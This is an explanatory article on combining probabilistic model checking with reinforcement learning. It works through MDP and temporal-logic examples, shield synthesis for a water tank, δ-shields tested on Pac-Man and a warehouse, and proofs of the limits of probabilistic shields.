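# Combining model checking and reinforcement learning to verify learned controllers against temporal-logic properties

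## Markov models, temporal logic and what a model checker computes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot, a game character or a network link. The program picks an action, the environment changes, and the program receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The resulting controller is now usually a neural network, and the procedure does not guarantee what it will do in situations it rarely met in training.

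Model checking is a technique from computer science that takes a mathematical model of a system and a property written in a formal language, and computes whether the model has the property. Engineers have mostly applied it to hardware designs and communication protocols. Probabilistic model checking deals with systems that involve chance, and it can compute a probability, such as a 0.03 probability of failure, as well as a yes-or-no result. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace its first algorithms to the 1980s, when researchers were finding it hard to establish that randomised algorithms were correct. They also describe a growing exchange with reinforcement learning. This exchange is easy because both fields often use the same kind of model.

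### A robot with two routes

That model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, and a set of actions. For each state and each action available in it, the MDP gives the probability of moving to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Model checking also uses labels that mark states with simple facts such as "goal" or "collision", and reinforcement learning uses a reward for each state and action.

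A robot in state s has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and it can choose between two actions. Action "short" reaches the goal with probability 0.8, drops the robot into the hole with probability 0.1 and leaves it in s with probability 0.1. Action "long" takes it to an intermediate state m, and the next step from m leads to the goal with probability 0.7, to the hole with probability 0.02 and back to s with probability 0.28. The run ends when the robot reaches the goal or falls into the hole. The model has four states and a choice of action only in s, so the whole calculation can be done by hand.

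A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, call it a "strategy" and allow it to depend on the entire history of the run and to choose at random. The simplest policies depend only on the current state and always choose the same action there. The robot has two such policies, "always short" and "always long".

When a policy makes every choice in an MDP, the result is a Markov chain, called the policy's induced Markov chain, in which each state has a single distribution over next states. If the policy picks actions at random, this distribution is the average of the actions' distributions, each weighted by the probability that the policy picks that action.

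On a Markov chain the interesting probabilities come out of linear equations. Let p be the probability, starting in s, of reaching the goal without falling into the hole. Under the short policy the robot either succeeds at once or stays in s and faces the same prospects again:

p = 0.8 + 0.1 · p, so p = 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.889.

The long policy needs one unknown for each of the two states:

p(s) = p(m) and p(m) = 0.7 + 0.28 · p(s), so p(s) = 0.7 / 0.72 = 0.972.

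The remaining 11.1% and 2.8% of runs end in the hole. For a chain with a million states, a model checker solves the same kind of equations, with up to a million unknowns. It first searches the graph for states that cannot reach the goal and sets their values to 0. Without this step, a state that only loops back to itself would contribute the equation p = p, which any number solves.

### What a penalty in the reward can and cannot do

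Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return of a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards of successive steps and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Someone who wants "at most 1% collisions" has to express that requirement through this sum, usually by subtracting a penalty c whenever a collision happens.

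In the robot example, let the reward be 1 for reaching the goal and −c for falling into the hole, with a small penalty k for each step. Discounting is omitted to keep the arithmetic short. The short policy takes 1.11 steps on average and the long one 2.78, and the long policy has the higher expected return when c > 20k − 1. The learner therefore switches to the long route once c exceeds 1 if k = 0.1, and once c exceeds 9 if k = 0.5. This condition doesn't specify an acceptable probability of falling into the hole. For a given c, how often the robot falls depends on the other terms in the reward.

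If the requirement is that at most 1% of runs end in the hole, no policy in this model can meet it, since even the long route ends there in 2.8% of runs. A learner with a penalty of a million will still return the long policy, with no sign that it breaks the requirement. If the limit is 5%, a policy that takes the short route at random on about 22.5% of its visits to s meets it exactly and needs 2.33 steps on average, fewer than the long route. No value of c makes this policy the only optimal one. The learner always prefers the short route when c is below the switching point and the long route when c is above it. At the switching point, both policies and every mixture of them tie.

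The same problem arises beyond the robot example. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a state between them. Tossing a fair coin in every state solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that a learner arrives at such a policy. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that in deep learning generally, a coefficient fixes the trade-off between the task and the requirement but does not directly set the level reached. Finding a coefficient that gives the right level takes trial and error, and each trial is a training run. In one of their examples, which concerns the size of a network and not its safety, the search took seven runs.

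Experiments on simulated walking and running tasks show the same dilemma. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) reports that coefficients of 0.1 or less often led to high reward but many violations, while coefficients from 1 to 100 usually led to fewer violations but poor reward. Varying the coefficient did not guarantee that the policy would meet the constraint.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021), by contrast, derives conditions under which a large enough finite penalty does make the optimal controller safe. But "safe" there means staying permanently within a set of states from which the controller can always avoid failure. Neither s nor m belongs to such a set, because every action in them carries some risk, and a bound like 1% or 5% only matters in such states. How large the penalty must be also depends on the discount factor and on the system's dynamics, which a learner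 normally does not know, and a needlessly large penalty can spoil exploration.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) favors penalties over explicit constraints because constraints can shrink the set of policies the learner may consider, and because learning to estimate rare costs requires visiting unsafe states. These reasons may well be right, but they concern how well training goes, and a penalty still does not guarantee a bound on unsafe behavior.

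The penalty can also include the bound, so that it penalizes only the amount by which the collision rate exceeds 1%. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties of this kind typically match the constrained problem exactly only if the coefficient grows without limit, and large coefficients make deep reinforcement learning noisy and overcautious. The learner also has only an estimate of its collision rate from sampled runs. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents a planning algorithm for problems with risk bounds, concludes that nobody can guarantee that a policy trained with penalties respects the bound without explicitly computing that policy's probability of failure. This conclusion seems hard to avoid. Probabilistic model checking computes that probability.

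### Writing the requirement down

A model checker needs the requirement in an unambiguous language. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs, describes single runs. Its formulas combine facts about states using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "implies" (→) and the temporal operators X (in the next state), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until). Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) bounds the probability that a run has such a property. The original PCTL allows only one temporal operator inside each probability bound, but the property language of the model checker PRISM combines PCTL with full LTL.

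| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| G ¬collision | No collision ever happens. |
| F goal | The run reaches the goal sooner or later. |
| ¬hole U goal | The run reaches the goal, and no hole comes before it. |
| G (request → F answer) | Every request gets an answer at some point. |
| P≥0.95 [¬hole U goal] | With probability at least 0.95, the run reaches the goal and no hole comes before it. |
| P≥0.8 [F≤10 goal] | With probability at least 0.8, the run reaches the goal within 10 steps. |
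| P≤0.01 [F collision] | At most 1% of runs contain a collision. |

The first four formulas are true or false of a single run, and the last three of a whole Markov chain. One collision during a test does not refute the last formula.

The robot's requirement is the fifth formula. The short policy gives a probability of 0.889 and fails it, while the long policy gives 0.972 and passes. When no policy is fixed, Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish two questions about whether the formula holds. Verifying an MDP means checking whether the formula holds under every possible policy. This MDP fails because the short policy is a counterexample. Synthesis means finding a policy under which the formula holds, such as the long policy. In the numerical versions, the model checker computes the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy can produce, which are 0.889 and 0.972 in this model.

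Properties of runs come in two basic kinds, safety and liveness. A safety property states that something bad never happens. Any violation shows after finitely many steps and cannot be undone, as when a robot falls into a hole it must avoid. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. No finite part of a run can refute it, because the good thing might still happen later. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. Only the conference-room requirement is a safety property. A robot that never leaves its storage room satisfies it, so a guarantee of safety alone can be worth little. The formula ¬hole U goal combines both kinds, requiring that the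 robot avoid the hole until it reaches the goal (safety) and that it eventually reach the goal (liveness).

### Automata and products

The equations above worked because they needed only the robot's current state. Many formulas also depend on where the robot has been. Suppose the robot must reach the goal without entering the hole and may pass through m at most once, written (¬hole U goal) ∧ G (m → X G ¬m). In state s, the checker now needs to know whether the robot has already visited m. It tracks this with an automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of the run one after another and updates its own state, here from "m not yet visited" to "m visited once" to "formula broken". The checker then builds the product by running the MDP and the automaton in step, so that each combined state records both the robot's position and the automaton's state. State s splits into two, and the problem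 on the product is again one of reaching certain states.

After the split, "always long" succeeds with probability only 0.7, because a return to s forces a second visit to m. "Always short" still gives 0.889. The best policy chooses long the first time and short after that, which gives 0.7 + 0.28 · 0.889 = 0.949 and just misses the bound of 0.95. No fixed choice in s can achieve this probability, so the policy needs memory, which the automaton state provides.

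For formulas about infinite runs, the automaton needs a different acceptance condition. In the two-office example, the automaton of Manganaris and colleagues cycles through three states as the robot visits one office and then the other, and it accepts a run that returns it to its first state infinitely often. The checker looks in the product for end components, which are sets of states where some policy can keep the run forever. It then works out which of them satisfy the formula and computes the probability of reaching those. The time needed to check an MDP grows polynomially with the size of the model, but for full LTL it can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

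### The best value over all policies

If there are only two simple policies, one can solve the equations for each and compare the results. With ten actions in each of a hundred states, there are 10¹⁰⁰ simple policies, so a checker needs another way to find the best value. It can use linear programming or policy iteration, which improves one policy step by step, but probabilistic model checkers most commonly use value iteration.

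It starts with 1 for the goal and 0 for every other state. In each round it recomputes every state's value from the values of the round before, taking the best action:

new value of s = the larger of 0.8 + 0.1 · (old value of s) and (old value of m)

new value of m = 0.7 + 0.28 · (old value of s)

After n rounds, the value of s is the highest probability of reaching the goal from s within n steps without falling into the hole. The last column of the table shows the same update with s and m starting at 1 instead of 0.

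| Round | Value of s, starting from 0 | Better action in s | Value of s, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | short | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.880 | short | 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.924 | long | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.946 | long | 0.974 |
| 5 | 0.959 | long | 0.974 |
| 6 | 0.965 | long | 0.973 |

For one or two steps the short route is better. From the third round on the long route wins, and the values close in on 0.972. (Q-learning, a standard algorithm of reinforcement learning, uses much the same update, with sampled transitions in place of known probabilities and rewards in place of the formula.)

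A small change in the values from one round to the next does not prove that they are near their limit, so a program that stops when the change is small can give a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.03, the program stops after round 4, reports 0.946 and wrongly concludes that the bound of 0.95 is out of reach. Real tools use much smaller thresholds, but the flaw is the same in principle. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that until a few years earlier every implementation relied on a rule of this sort, without any guarantee. The solution is to compute upper bounds as well and stop when the upper and lower bounds nearly meet. After round 5 the true value must lie between 0.959 and 0.974, so it exceeds 0.95.

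In models with loops that a policy can follow forever, the upper values may get stuck above the true value, so the checker has to transform the model first or use a more refined method. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), which proposes one of the newer methods, reports that plain value iteration with the old rule was accurate enough on most case studies. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) points to practical benchmarks on which it was not, so anyone who quotes a model checker's number as a proof should know which variant produced it.

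### Why the number of states explodes

The computations described so far require the checker to go through all the states, and a state has to record everything that affects the future. A robot on a 10 by 10 grid has 100 possible positions. With three moving obstacles, the model needs a state for every combination of positions, which makes 100⁴, or a hundred million. A fourth obstacle raises this to ten billion, and storing one 8-byte number per state then takes 80 gigabytes. This exponential growth in the number of states with the number of variables is called the state explosion problem. Taking the product with an automaton multiplies the number again.

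Model checking is sometimes feasible even for very large models. In their 2025 overview, Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol on Markov chains with more than 10¹⁰ states. This worked because the protocol is regular, and symbolic methods can store a repeated pattern once instead of listing each state. A neural network's choices need not follow any such pattern, so one should not expect the same savings with learned controllers. Fixing the policy does help, because the checker then only has to visit states that the policy can reach. If positions or speeds are real numbers, there are infinitely many states, so the checker cannot list them and needs an abstraction, a simpler model that stands for the original. The result holds for the original only if the abstraction includes all of its behaviour.

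### The form of the guarantee

The final result is always a statement that a particular policy satisfies a particular formula in a particular model. For example, the long policy satisfies P≥0.95 [¬hole U goal] in the four-state model. The policy, the model and the formula each limit how useful the result is.

Of the model, the formula and the policy, the model is usually the weakest. Suppose the true probability of falling into the hole from m is 0.04 instead of 0.02, with the return to s correspondingly less likely. Then the long policy succeeds with probability 0.7 / 0.74 = 0.946 and violates the bound. An error of two percentage points in one number reverses the verdict, and the checker cannot detect the error. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists this mismatch between model and world among the field's open problems.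 The checker also verifies only what the formula specifies, so if the robot must not run over the cat, the formula has to include that requirement. Further training produces a different policy, to which the old result does not apply.

Researchers can run such a check before, during or after training. Before training there is no policy to check, so the model checker analyzes the actions. In the robot's model, it can compute the highest probability of success still achievable after each action, which is 0.897 for the short route and 0.972 for the long one. A component that blocks unsafe actions, called a shield, can then rule out the short route from the first attempt. The result applies to any policy the learner ends up with, as long as the shield keeps blocking that route.

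During training, the formula can define the reward, for instance by rewarding the learner for each step the automaton takes towards acceptance. Alternatively, a model checker can examine intermediate policies and return any failures as training data. In both cases, the quality of the final policy still depends on how well the learning went.

After training, the policy is fixed, and a tool such as COOL-MC can build the Markov chain it induces and pass that chain to the model checker Storm. Of the three checks, only this one examines the finished controller, including any flaws introduced in training. If the controller fails, someone still has to repair it and run the check again.

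## A water tank: computing the safe actions before training

A shield has to be ready before training starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute one from an LTL formula and a rough model of the environment. Bloem and other researchers had proposed shields two years earlier for reactive systems in general, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs, and the 2017 paper adapted them to learners. Its running example is a hot water tank.

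The tank holds 100 litres. Once a second, the controller decides whether the inlet valve is open or closed. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and while it is closed, none. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy consumption depends on the water level in a way the designers do not know, so they leave it to reinforcement learning to find a cheap way of running the tank. They do know what must never happen. The tank must not run dry or overflow, and after every switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, because frequent switching wears it out. In LTL:

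G (level > 0) ∧ G (level < 100)

∧ G ((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

∧ G ((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The second line requires a valve that is open now and closed a second later to stay closed for the two seconds after that. The third line sets the same requirement for opening. The whole formula is a safety property.

### From the formula to a game

Because of the valve rule, the safe actions depend on the valve's history as well as on the water level. An automaton tracks this history with six states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether two, one or no seconds remain before it may switch again. A further state, the error state, records a violation. A level below 1 litre or above 99 litres already counts as a violation.

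The method also needs an abstraction of the tank, so Alshiekh and colleagues divide the 100 litres into 100 one-litre bands. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second (inflow minus outflow), so it stays in its band or moves up by one or two. With the valve closed, it stays in its band or drops by one. The abstraction leaves out the heater and contains no probabilities. It only has to be conservative, meaning that it includes every sequence of levels the real tank can produce. A finite abstraction can therefore be correct even though the real level varies continuously and nobody knows the exact flows.

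Without probabilities, a checker cannot compute how likely an accident is, so it has to account for everything the abstraction permits. It does this by treating the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. The controller sets the valve, and the environment picks the next level from those the abstraction allows. The environment wins if the run ever reaches the error state. The game has 602 positions, of which 600 combine one of 6 automaton states with one of 100 bands. The other two are the error state and a state for runs in which the level does something the abstraction rules out, such as dropping by 5 litres in a second. The controller automatically wins in this last state, because otherwise the environment could always win by breaking the rules, and no shield would exist.

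### Removing the lost positions by hand

From some positions, the opponent can force a violation even though none has occurred yet. The algorithm finds these positions by working backwards from the violations. In each round, it removes every position where the opponent can answer any controller action with a move that leads to a violation or to a position removed earlier. When a round removes nothing, the remaining positions form the winning region, from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this takes time proportional to the size of the game.

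In the tank, the removal ends quickly:

| Round | Removed near the bottom | Removed near the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valve closed, 1 or 2 seconds left to wait, level 1 to 2 litres | Valve open, 1 or 2 seconds left to wait, level 97 to 99 litres |
| 2 | Valve closed, 2 seconds left to wait, level 2 to 3 litres | Valve open, 2 seconds left to wait, level 95 to 97 litres |
| 3 | Nothing | Nothing |

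The first round, for example, removes the position in which the tank holds 1.5 litres and the valve must stay closed for another second, because the opponent can draw a full litre and bring the level below 1. The second round removes a position with 2.5 litres, because the level can drop to 1.5 with a second still to wait, and the first round already removed that position. Apart from the two bands at the ends of the tank, the computation removes only nine positions.

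The shield allows an action if every possible outcome lies in the winning region. After the controller closes the valve, two seconds of waiting remain and the level may have dropped by one band. Positions with the valve closed and two seconds left are lost below 3 litres, so the controller may close the valve only at 4 litres or more. After it opens the valve, two seconds also remain and the level may have risen by up to two bands. These positions are lost from 95 litres upwards, so the controller may open the valve only below 93 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two thresholds. Arithmetic confirms them, since three seconds with the valve closed can lower the level by 3 litres (4 − 3 = 1) and three seconds with it open can raise the level by 6 (93 + 6 = 99).

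A filter that checked only one second ahead would let the controller close the valve at 3.5 litres, because the tank would still hold at least 2.5 litres a second later. But the valve would then have to stay closed for two more seconds, and the controller couldn't prevent the level from sinking to as low as 0.5 litres.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A *preemptive* shield acts before the choice and gives the learner a list of safe actions. At 3.5 litres with the valve open, this list contains only "open". The learner is effectively training in an MDP without the unsafe actions. A *post-posed* shield acts after the choice, leaving a safe action unchanged and replacing an unsafe one, so it also works with a finished policy that cannot take a list as input.

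When a post-posed shield replaces an action that the learner chose, the designer has to decide what reward to assign to the original action. A penalty discourages the learner from choosing it again. Alternatively, the designer can assign it the reward that the replacement earned, but the learner may then keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training, because even penalties don't guarantee that the final policy never chooses unsafe actions. The learner can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield then executes the first safe one.

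Könighofer and colleagues, some of whom developed the original method, compare the two designs in their review. A preemptive shield leaves the final choice to the learner and is easy to add to versions of common learning algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), that accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-posed shield is also generally easy to add, but it can slow exploration and make it less clear which action earned a reward. They recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield actually executed.

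### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields. The first is correctness. As long as the real environment behaves as the abstraction allows, no run violates the formula during or after training, and the shield always has at least one action to offer. The run must start in the winning region, where every position has an action that keeps the game in that region whatever the opponent does. A shielded controller would therefore keep the tank between 1 and 99 litres even if it chose actions at random.

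The second property is minimum interference, which means the shield blocks an action only if it has to. For every blocked action, the proof constructs an MDP that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability no matter what the learner does next. This MDP could therefore be the real environment. However, interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction. If the outflow of the real tank never exceeded 0.5 litres per second, closing the valve at 3 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still block it.

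The paper also shows that learning algorithms that converge in an ordinary MDP still converge with a shield if the learner can observe the shield's state and the shield's rule for replacing actions stays fixed.

The guarantee holds only while the abstraction is correct. If the tank springs a leak and loses 3 litres in a second, the game moves to the state in which the controller wins by default, and the proof no longer covers the water level. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can keep a system out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

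### The experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in simulation. The table combines results from their preprint and the version they published in 2018 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference.

| Task | Learner | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid with walls and bombs; visit regions in a given order | Q-learning | 2 seconds | Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards |
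| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-learning | 0.6 seconds | Same |
| Car driving around a block | Deep Q-network | 2 seconds | The unshielded car still crashed at the end of training; the shielded car never did |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a related algorithm | Under 1 second | All learners found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |
| Pac-Man in an 18 × 5 maze with one ghost | Approximate Q-learning | Under 7 seconds | The shielded learner cleared the maze from the first episode |

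In the 9 × 9 grid, a learner that received a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield did not reach the maximum reward, which is consistent with the difficulties with penalties in the robot example. The shield's design also mattered, since in the larger grid only a learner that submitted rankings of three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the optimal path.

In place of the Pac-Man experiment, the preprint has one with less favourable results, on the Atari game *Seaquest*. The player steers a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out and must not surface without divers while it still has enough oxygen. The shield prevented all violations of these two rules but did not improve the learner's performance. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore conclude in the preprint that shielded learners do at least as well as unshielded ones, whereas in the 2018 version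 they state that learning improved in every scenario. The preprint's weaker claim is more reliable. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that a shield can hinder learning, because visits to unsafe states sometimes help a learner to generalise.

These experiments provide little evidence about how well the method works with a poor model. The abstraction was exact in both grids. In *Seaquest*, the learner received only the screen image, but the shield read depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator.

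Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the main downside of their approach is that someone must already have an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when. They argue that this is unavoidable if the safe actions depend on the state of the environment. This seems right, since a learner without such knowledge can only discover a fatal action by taking it. Their claim that building an abstraction is worth the effort has less support, because they tested it on tasks whose rules are easy to write down.

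### Generating the model automatically

The one-litre bands suit the tank because its limits concern only the level. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues write in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) that, for many other systems with continuous states, a coarse grid is rarely sufficient and a fine one usually takes too much computation. They therefore transform the state space before dividing it up. The finished shield can also be too large for a small device. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that computes shields from models written for the model checker UPPAAL and compresses them for embedded hardware, although the tool does not yet sample random behaviour systematically. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into parts and computes the shield for them in parallel to save time.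 *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates decision trees that explain why a shield blocks an action. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield, which should make mistakes in the model easier to find.

Somebody still has to write that model. In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, automated this step for one family of environments. They extended MiniGrid, a popular library of grid worlds for reinforcement learning, with slippery tiles and additional moving agents, and called the result MiniGridSafe. The workflow has three steps, all within an ordinary Python training script:

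1. One command translates the environment into a model in PRISM's language. If other agents are present, the model is a game in which they act as opponents.
2. The shield tool Tempest, which builds on Storm, computes the risk of every action in every state, once and before training.
3. A wrapper around the environment passes the list of allowed actions to the learner at every step.

Previously, users had to write the PRISM model themselves, read Tempest's output table with their own code and connect it to the learner. The new version also uses sound methods to compute the risks in games, so the shield does not depend on the kind of stopping rule that gave a wrong answer in the robot example.

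Pranger and Könighofer trained PPO in two of these environments and averaged the results of five runs for each setting. In the first, the agent has to avoid lava and slips north or south on some tiles with probability 0.1. One shield blocked only actions with more than a 1% risk of ending in the lava, and the other used a threshold of 0.1%. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. Without one, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training.

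In the second environment, an adversary patrolled the grid, and the shield allowed no risk of being caught. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and persistently avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily.

In MiniGridSafe, the model matches the environment because both come from the same definition. A real water tank has no such definition, so its shield depends on someone specifying the flow limits correctly. Some simulated environments also need to be simplified. MASA's *Shielding*, a set of tutorials for another Python library, includes a version of Pac-Man with coins that needs a discrete abstraction before the library can compute safety bounds. Tempest stores every state of the model individually, so it can handle only small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan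 to add symbolic methods and automatic translations for more libraries, including the robot simulator Isaac Lab.

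## Pac-Man: blocking actions when some risk must be accepted

A classical shield like the water tank's does not account for how likely a violation is, so it blocks far too many actions when chance can cause harm at any time. Both of the robot's routes carry some risk of ending in the hole, so such a shield would leave the robot no allowed action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020; first preprint 2018) replaces the yes-or-no test with a probability. Its shield allows actions nearly as safe as the safest available and blocks the rest. The paper tests the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and on a simulated warehouse with forklifts.

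### Learning the ghosts and leaving out the dots

To compute a probability, the checker needs a model of how the ghosts move. Jansen and colleagues observe each ghost in small mazes and count its moves. They assume that a ghost reacts to Pac-Man's rough position, such as near or far and north or south, rather than his exact position. If a ghost turned left at a junction in 60 of 100 observations with Pac-Man close by to the west, the model gives that turn a probability of 0.6. They keep observing until more data would no longer change the result much.

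These probabilities make the maze an MDP. Each state includes the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whose turn it is, but not which dots are left. The dots affect only the score, and leaving them out shrinks the model for one maze from roughly 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The authors report a reduction of at least ten orders of magnitude in all their experiments. The learner still plays the full game with the dots.

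A model with 10¹² states is still too large to check in one piece, so the model checker Storm analyzes only the next ten steps from each position where Pac-Man has to decide. This gives many separate problems of about a million states each, which leave out ghosts that cannot reach Pac-Man within ten steps. The horizon is also short because the probability of getting caught in the long run is often 1 whatever Pac-Man does, and because errors in the learned ghost model grow with every step. For the largest maze, Storm ran 269,426 times and needed about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

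Jansen and colleagues also save time by computing the risk from each ghost separately and combining the results as if they were independent. This can understate the danger. If Pac-Man stands in a corridor with a ghost at each end, he can escape either ghost alone by walking away from it, so each risk is low when computed separately, even though walking away from one ghost leads him to the other.

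### The threshold δ

For each action a, let val(a) be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve after taking a, and let opt be the smallest of these values in the current state. The shield allows a if

δ · val(a) ≤ opt,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. An allowed action can be at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one. In the robot's model, the lowest risk of the hole is 0.103 after the short route and 0.028 after the long one, so the long route always passes. The short route fares as follows:

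| δ | δ · val(short) | Compared with opt = 0.028 | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 | Larger | Long only |
| 0.5 | 0.051 | Larger | Long only |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | Smaller | Both |
| 0 | 0 | Smaller | Both |

The short route becomes available once δ drops to about 0.27. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes the test, so the learner always has at least one action available. The designer can change δ during training without rerunning the model checker, for example by lowering it when the learner stops making progress and restoring it afterwards.

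If some action carries no risk, opt is 0, and for any δ above 0 the test rejects every action that carries risk. In such states the shield is as strict as a classical one.

### Results in the maze and the warehouse

Pac-Man earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 for getting caught. The table shows averages over 300 training games with a simple form of Q-learning.

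| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but the safety results in the table are less impressive. A game ends only when Pac-Man clears the maze or a ghost catches him, so ghosts still caught the shielded player in 16% of games in the smallest maze and in every game in the largest. In the largest maze, the shield only kept him alive long enough to collect more dots. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed.

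In the warehouse, a forklift had to fetch packages and carry them to the exit without colliding with other forklifts. The researchers varied how much of the floor the shield covered. Without a shield, the learner completed 16% of its runs and scored −186 on average. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised these figures to 31% and −28, and shielding the nearest eight raised them to 71% and 420. Covering more crossings had little further effect, so it may be enough to compute a shield for the places where most collisions happen.

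Both learners were basic. The Pac-Man player received as input only the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. A stronger learner would probably have avoided more ghosts without help, so it might not show the gains in the table.

### Small risks add up

The value val(a) assumes that the learner acts as safely as possible after taking a, but nothing forces it to. It can keep taking slightly risky actions, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability. They considered using the worst later behaviour instead of the best, but such a shield may block every action.

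Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) begin their objection to δ-shields in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* by pointing out that these shields do not bound the risk over a whole run. People who ask for probabilistic safety want such a bound, for example "at most 20% of runs end in an accident".

Their example has three stages. In each of the first two, the controller chooses between a cautious action, which moves on without risk, and a risky action, which causes an accident with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves on. The third stage has only one action, which causes an accident with probability 0.1.

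| First stage | Second stage | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0.1 |
| Cautious | Risky | 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 |
| Risky | Cautious | 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 |
| Risky | Risky | 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0.271 |

In both of the first two stages, val is 0.19 for the risky action and 0.1 for the cautious one. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the risky action each time, because 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.095 is below 0.1. The controller can therefore reach an accident probability of 0.271. Heck and colleagues introduce the example with a bound of 0.1, which a single risky action already exceeds, but their later calculation uses a bound of 0.2, which permits one risky action but not two. No δ enforces this limit, because the shield allows both risky actions up to a δ of about 0.53 and neither above that. A correct shield has to base what it allows in the second stage on what happened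 in the first.

The objection also applies to the lava shields in MiniGridSafe, which blocked actions with more than a 1% risk. If each step has a 1% chance of causing an accident, the shield allows every step, but the chance of an accident over 100 steps is 63%.

### Why no shield can be safe and allow every safe policy

Classical shields combine safety with minimum interference. Heck and colleagues prove that when the safety bound is a probability strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can both enforce the bound and leave every safe policy unchanged.

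Their proof uses a model with five states and a bound of 0.5. In concrete terms, a fair coin flip sends the controller into a left or a right room, where it can either leave safely or press a button that always causes an accident.

Suppose a shield allows every safe policy. A policy that presses the button only in the left room leads to an accident in half of all runs, which meets the bound. A policy that presses it only in the right room also meets the bound, so the shield must allow both policies. If a third policy presses the button in both rooms, the shield can't distinguish it from the left-only policy in the left room or from the right-only policy in the right room, because the run so far and the proposed action are the same. The shield therefore allows the press in either room, and every run ends in an accident, so the shield is not safe.

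Adding a random first step to the model extends the argument to other bounds. For a bound of 0.1, this step ends the run in an accident with probability 0.05, enters the two-room model with probability 0.1, and ends the run safely otherwise. The total accident probability is then 0.05 + 0.1 · p, where p is the accident probability in the two rooms, and it is at most 0.1 exactly when p is at most 0.5.

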